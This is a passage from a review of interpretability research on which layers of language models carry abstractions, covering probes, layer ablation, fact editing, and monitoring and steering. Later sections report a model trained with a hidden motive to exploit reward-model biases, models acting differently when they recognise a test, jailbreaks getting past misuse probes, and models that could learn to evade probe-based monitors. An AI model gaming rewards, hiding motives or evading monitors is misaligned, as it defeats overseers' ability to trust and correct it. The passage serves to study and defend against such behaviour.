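| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

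BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any removal. Removing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, so that information clearly mattered. The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, but removing that information did not lower accuracy.

The result for grammatical relations is less clear. BERT's states have 768 coordinates, so removing any 738 directions destroys almost everything. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words masked, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% after both targeted and random removal. In that version, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point, so that information may matter slightly.

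Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode. But it shows only that BERT doesn't need phrase boundaries after the last layer, and BERT may have used them earlier.

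### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran a more drastic test on GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. They either skipped one layer, which removes everything it contributes, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original top predictions. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Changing the middle layers did the least damage.

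Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 13 depended heavily on what layer 12 added, running layer 13 first should badly disrupt its output. The mild effect suggests that much of what neighbouring layers add doesn't depend on their order. A property can therefore be easiest to decode after layer 12 even if the model's performance hardly depends on that layer.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages of processing:

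| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text | Probe accuracy rises in earlier studies, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words become common from the midpoint and peak at about 85% depth |
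| Residual sharpening | Clears away features and words that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular words are most common in the last layers |

They present the stages as a hypothesis and say that the boundaries are blurred and may differ for particular kinds of token. The evidence for the feature engineering stage comes partly from probing, so it can't independently confirm what probes find in the middle layers.

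### Whether deep layers compute anything new

If depth lets a model build more abstract ideas from simpler ones, later layers should depend on the results of earlier ones, and harder problems should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested both predictions on Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the hidden state, mostly on ten maths problems.

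Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on later layers, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. When the researchers skipped layers only for earlier tokens, the second half barely affected later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-word prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

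They found that neither the difficulty of a maths problem nor the number of steps in a factual question changed the average depth of the important layers. This result, which comes from interventions rather than probes, counts against the idea that difficult or complex content needs deeper layers. But they used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty, and the average depth can stay the same even when the importance of individual layers changes. Some small models trained from scratch on maths did use more layers for later steps.

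Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. The maps could still fit well overall without capturing features found only in the larger model, if those features account for little of the variance.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reached a similar conclusion from how performance improves with depth. They used about 200 measurements from the Chinchilla family of models to separate the effects of width, depth and training data. The part of the prediction error due to limited depth was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

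Averaging would produce this pattern. If $L$ layers each estimate the same correction with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\varepsilon_i\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

so doubling the layers halves the squared error. In Pythia 410M, most middle layers also turned the state by similarly small angles, and consecutive updates were only weakly related. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers average out errors and few build on one another. The scaling pattern doesn't prove this, because their toy networks could also produce it when they learned a smooth transformation and hadn't finished training.

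Such redundancy may come mainly from the design of transformers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models with a baseline and concludes that the redundancy is architectural, not a fault in training.

Training does make layers depend on each other more, however. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured what neighbouring layers add only when they run together. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, the joint part for two layers is

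$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

The joint part is zero if layer $j$ adds the same thing with or without layer $i$. In Pythia 6.9B, it grew during training from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's usual contribution. For groups of six layers, it grew from 0.02 to 1.40. Kim and Lim also found that removing the joint parts did more damage than removing a random vector of the same size in all 35 combinations of model and group size.

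The random vector is a weak comparison because most random directions in a wide residual stream have little to do with anything the model uses. A joint part taken from another text would be a stronger comparison. The measurements also compare normal runs with runs that skip layers, so some of the dependence may reflect how poorly a layer handles unfamiliar input.

Kim and Lim's results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that layers work independently. They are compatible with gradual refinement, since a layer can depend on the one before it and still make a small adjustment of a familiar kind. These studies don't rule out that deep layers form new abstractions, but a layer's depth is poor evidence that it forms them.

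### Tracing and editing facts

Meng and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to find which weights hold a fact. They introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and combined it with ROME, a method for editing weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the two methods agree.

In one of their examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name reduces this to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original outputs of several neighbouring feed-forward blocks at one token and measures how much of the probability comes back:

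$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, restored}) - P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})}{P(\text{Seattle}) - P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})}$$

If restoring them brought the probability back to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5. On average, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in fairly early feed-forward blocks, so they chose to edit the weights there. ROME changes the matrix $W$ that holds a block's output vectors:

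$$W' = W + u k^{\top}$$

For an input $x$, this adds $(k\cdot x)\,u$ to the block's output. The added term is large when $x$ resembles the block's usual input for the Space Needle, and small otherwise. With a suitable $u$, the model names a different city.

Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME's success confirms that tracing found the right place, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers well outside the usual editing range of 4 to 9. At layer 6, the default for editing, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

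ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that layer. But the high success rate also supports the main conclusion, because if researchers can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. An edit at layer 6 may leave the old fact where it was and add a new answer that outweighs it in the residual stream.

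Hase and colleagues also tried other edits, including erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing predicted success best when the goal of the edit, like that of tracing, was to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Unnatural states and shared work

Most of these interventions create hidden states that the model would never produce on its own. A patched run puts the state of "turmeric" in a sentence about a cherry, and causal tracing starts from corrupted embeddings. If the model then fails, it may have lost useful information, or it may be unable to process the unfamiliar state. Massive activations in Llama 2 7B show the difference, since setting them to zero is disastrous but setting them to their average is harmless. Qian and Scherrer guarded against this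 problem when they patched in an average of many states, rescaling it to a normal length because averaging shortens vectors.

Other parts of the model can also respond to an intervention. When one component is removed, later ones change what they do and sometimes make up for the loss, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some layers twice, and shows that the effects of single removals don't add up. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the prediction error by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. The paper notes that this discrepancy doesn't by itself show that the layers compensate for each other.

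When several components share the work, deleting and restoring can give opposite answers. Suppose attention heads A and B both carry a cherry's colour to the last token:

| | Delete A from a normal run | Restore A in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No change | The answer returns |
| The model needs both heads | The answer is lost | No change |

Deleting a head makes it look useless if another head can take over its role, and restoring a head makes it look useless if it only works together with another. The same is true of layers. This could explain why Almeida and colleagues found so little when they patched heads one at a time, and it is a good reason for causal tracing to restore several blocks at once. Both deleting and restoring groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960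 sets of three.

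## Choosing layers for monitoring and steering

Developers who want to monitor or control a model have to choose which layers to use, even though the evidence on where abstractions are stored is unsettled. A monitoring probe uses the hidden states of one or more layers to flag dangerous requests or answers. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change the model's behaviour, and its effect depends on the layer where they add it. Changing layers takes more work with sparse autoencoders and tools that translate hidden states into text, because researchers usually train these on a single layer.

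### Probes that watch for misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes to catch misuse of their models. Anthropic's probes use all the layers, while Google DeepMind's use a single middle layer, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). Anthropic's take a request and its answer as input and screen for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's take only the request and screen for help with cyberattacks, which the digest describes as harder to detect. Known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards, succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tested. Because the two systems have different targets and inputs, comparing them can't establish which choice of layers is better.

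Using every layer leaves the choice to training. If the probe is linear, its score is

$$s = b + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \cdot h^{\ell}$$

A linear probe that reads all layers at once can use what each layer added as well as the running total. For example, if $w_{12} = v$, $w_{11} = -v$ and all other weights are zero, the score depends only on $h^{12} - h^{11}$, which is what layer 12 added. But in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this probe has 131,072 weights instead of the 4,096 in a single-layer probe, so it needs more labelled examples or a stronger penalty on the weights. It can also rely on word-level cues from the early layers.

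A developer choosing one layer should compare how many harmful requests each layer's probe catches at a false-alarm rate the developer can tolerate. The best layer by this measure may not have the highest accuracy or AUROC. Overall accuracy shouldn't decide the choice because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

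Monitors of this kind are also becoming a commercial product. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would carry more weight.

### How the prompt moves the best layer

Two studies from 2025 disagreed about where language models represent emotions. One found them in early layers and the other in intermediate ones. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suspected that the difference came from the prompts and datasets. They trained a linear probe at every layer to identify which of six emotions a text expressed, using the state of the prompt's last token. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a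 dataset of tweets, with layers counted from 0:

| Prompt | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 57% | 54% | 52% | 57%, first at layer 3 |
| Instruction to identify the emotion | 63% | 70% | 81% | 81%, layers 25–27 |
| Same instruction, made longer | 58% | 54% | 54% | 58%, layers 5–9 |
| Instruction with examples | 67% | 73% | 78% | 78%, layers 24–26 |

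When the prompt asked for the emotion, probe accuracy peaked in the last quarter of the model's layers instead of the first quarter, and the best accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. The model prepares its answer at the last token of such a prompt, so the late peak may mostly reflect the answer it is about to give.

Maheswaran and Desarkar added the longer instruction to check whether examples help only by lengthening the prompt. The extra length lowered accuracy, so they conclude that length doesn't explain the benefit of examples. At layer 25, a longer instruction with the same intent lowered accuracy by 27 points, which is a worrying drop for a monitor. The emotion had become harder to read at that token. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the drop, because each prompt had its own probes.

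The effect also depended on the dataset. On Crowd-eVent, the instruction raised the best accuracy only from 73% to 81%, and the probe reached 81% by layer 15. A developer who used that dataset to choose a layer might pick layer 15, where accuracy on tweets is 11 points lower than at the best layer.

Maheswaran and Desarkar also calculated a direction for each emotion from pairs of texts, one expressing that emotion and the other expressing a different one. They then tested whether each direction gave the higher score to the text that expressed its emotion in a new pair. Directions calculated from one dataset were nearly as accurate on the others. This is encouraging, but choosing between two texts is easier than choosing among six emotions, and a monitor usually has to judge one text at a time.

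The layers that were best for reading emotion weren't sufficient for changing the model's answer. When Maheswaran and Desarkar patched in states from another text, they succeeded more often only if they replaced the residual stream at several consecutive layers, including later ones. Patching the attention or feed-forward outputs rarely worked, even across five layers. They infer that emotion information is spread over many layers. If they patched only the last token, another possible explanation is that attention brought the original emotion back from earlier tokens.

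### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Even within one layer, the best direction for reading a property can be a poor direction for steering. Suppose a property $y$ is either 1 or −1, $n$ is the length of the text, and the hidden state is

$$h = (y+n,\; n)$$

Suppose the state is $(y + n, n)$, where $y$ is −1 or 1 and $n$ represents length. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers $y$ exactly, because the two copies of $n$ cancel. But adding (1, −1) to the state raises the probe's reading by 2 and also lowers $n$ by 1. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the average states for the two values of $y$, changes $y$ from −1 to 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged.

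Feed-forward neurons use separate weights for detecting an input and for writing to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in both roles in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons write to the stream in an approximately fixed set of directions across layers. If so, a direction found at one layer should mean roughly the same thing at another, though different layers would process it afterwards.

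The effect of steering at one layer depends heavily on the layers after it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. A probe's layer profile contains no information about these connections. The layers that causal tracing picked out also did not match those where ROME could edit facts, which is another reason to test steering separately at each candidate layer.

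### Translating a hidden state into text

A probe tests for a property that researchers have already thought of. A natural language autoencoder instead describes a hidden state in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these tools at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the model's first $\ell$ layers, tries to rebuild the state from that text. Training minimises

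$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{\ell} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h^{\ell})$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The verbaliser improves by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. Nothing in this objective requires readable text, and early runs sometimes became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction, which makes a hidden code unlikely.

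The finished tools explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. They could still miss important features, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can rely on features that account for little of the variance.

Researchers can train linear probes at every layer with little compute, but these tools require much more. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, for one layer. At that rate, 60 layers would take about 35,000 processor-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way up for their main evaluations of three Claude models.

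They also tested whether the explanations could be used for steering. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit references to a mouse, rebuilt both versions as hidden states and called the difference $\Delta$. They then changed the original state to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

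"Rabbit" disappeared from the completions when $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, meaning the added vector was at least half as long as the state. But steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were barely coherent. Replacing the whole state with the rebuilt mouse version did not affect the rhyme.

The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the tool used a layer that an earlier study had linked to planning rhymes. So a plan can be readable at a layer that isn't the best place to change it. But the comparison involves two models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

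The explanations also often include invented quotations or names, though they usually get the general theme right. One explanation named a particular Korean chronicle that the text, which was about Korean historical records, didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text, but not claims about the model's reasoning. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the state, a limitation Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

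The Jacobian lens is an alternative that needs less compute and uses one linear map per layer. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in a function's input change its output, and the lens averages many of them over token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar hidden states and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readouts. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Its readouts are individual tokens, which are less expressive than a written explanation, but researchers can apply the lens at every layer.

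### An audit that depended on the layer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the motive behind such habits.

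For this task, the tool was trained at a layer just before the model's midpoint, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. Its explanations mentioned that bias, sometimes even in response to general questions. Explanations from a tool trained at a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned specific habits but not the idea connecting them. If abstraction rose steadily with depth, we would expect the general idea to be easier to find at the later layer.

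According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. One of those, a sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer, found features for individual biases but not for the general concept.

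The tool worked on the invented documents even though its own training text didn't include them. But its two copies started from the altered model, whose weights already contained the information, so the verbaliser might have recalled the documents instead of reading them from the hidden state. The failure at the later layer counts against this if the tool used there started from the same weights.

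The success rate is still low, and the choice of layer relied on knowledge that an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The auditor would need to train tools at several layers or find a promising layer with a method that takes less compute. A single tool at two-thirds depth could have missed the motive.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic also uses the tool to look for signs of evaluation awareness, where a model treats a conversation as a test, because a model might behave better when it recognises one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations described the conversation as a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability,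 Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations.

Occasional mistakes can inflate the count. If 1% of explanations wrongly mentioned a test and the errors were independent, the method would flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of responses. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests such errors are rare there, but they could be more common in texts that look like exams.

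As a further check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. Measured evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the changes were within the noise. They also steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations tested. This second check is partly circular, because the tool reads states that already contain the direction added by steering.

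The researchers steered at every layer, so their results can't show which layer is best. For each layer, they took the difference between the model's states on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a control prompt. They added these vectors at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of a state at the middle layer. Small additions can accumulate in the residual stream. In a 50-layer model, 50 identical additions of this size would total five average lengths, unless later layers removed some of them.

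Steering can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case in which subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%.

A monitor that reads the right layer can still fail if it samples the wrong tokens. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the tool detected awareness less often than the model's writing expressed it. Most of the 50 sampled tokens fell outside the passage that expressed suspicion, and even tokens next to that passage showed no sign of it.

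### Whether a monitor needs the right location

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this aim has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this translation, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor of written reasoning to catch. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

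If a monitor only has to predict reliably, the location of an abstraction hardly matters. A developer can try probes at every layer and keep the one that works best without finding out where the model computes the property. A probe that relies on a side effect of harmful intent is still useful as long as the two occur together. This reasoning fits the approach of Nanda and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind has moved from reverse-engineering models to measuring progress on proxy tasks that stand in for real safety problems.

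The objection is that they may stop occurring together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and the probes that Choo and colleagues tested lost a third of their accuracy when the wording was misleading. People who want to misuse a model have every reason to change their wording. Take two invented probes:

| | Familiar wording | New wording |
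|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 97% | 60% |
| Layer 18 | 94% | 88% |

A developer who tests only familiar wording will choose layer 6. Layer 18 does better when more than about 10% of requests have new wording, which follows from solving $94 - 6x > 97 - 37x$, where $x$ is the share of those requests.

A monitoring probe can rely on surface cues even at the layer that computes the property it is meant to detect, because those cues often remain readable there. Comparing layers on requests with new wording, languages and formats would expose this reliance, but it would not show where the model computes the property. Location matters more for steering, because the added vector has to reach the layers that use the property.

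Even a thorough comparison may not stay valid after further training. A model trained with penalties from a probe could learn to change the states the probe reads without changing its behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that neither laboratory's misuse system addresses this kind of evasion. Developers would therefore need to repeat the comparison after each round of training, using examples whose labels don't come from the probe.
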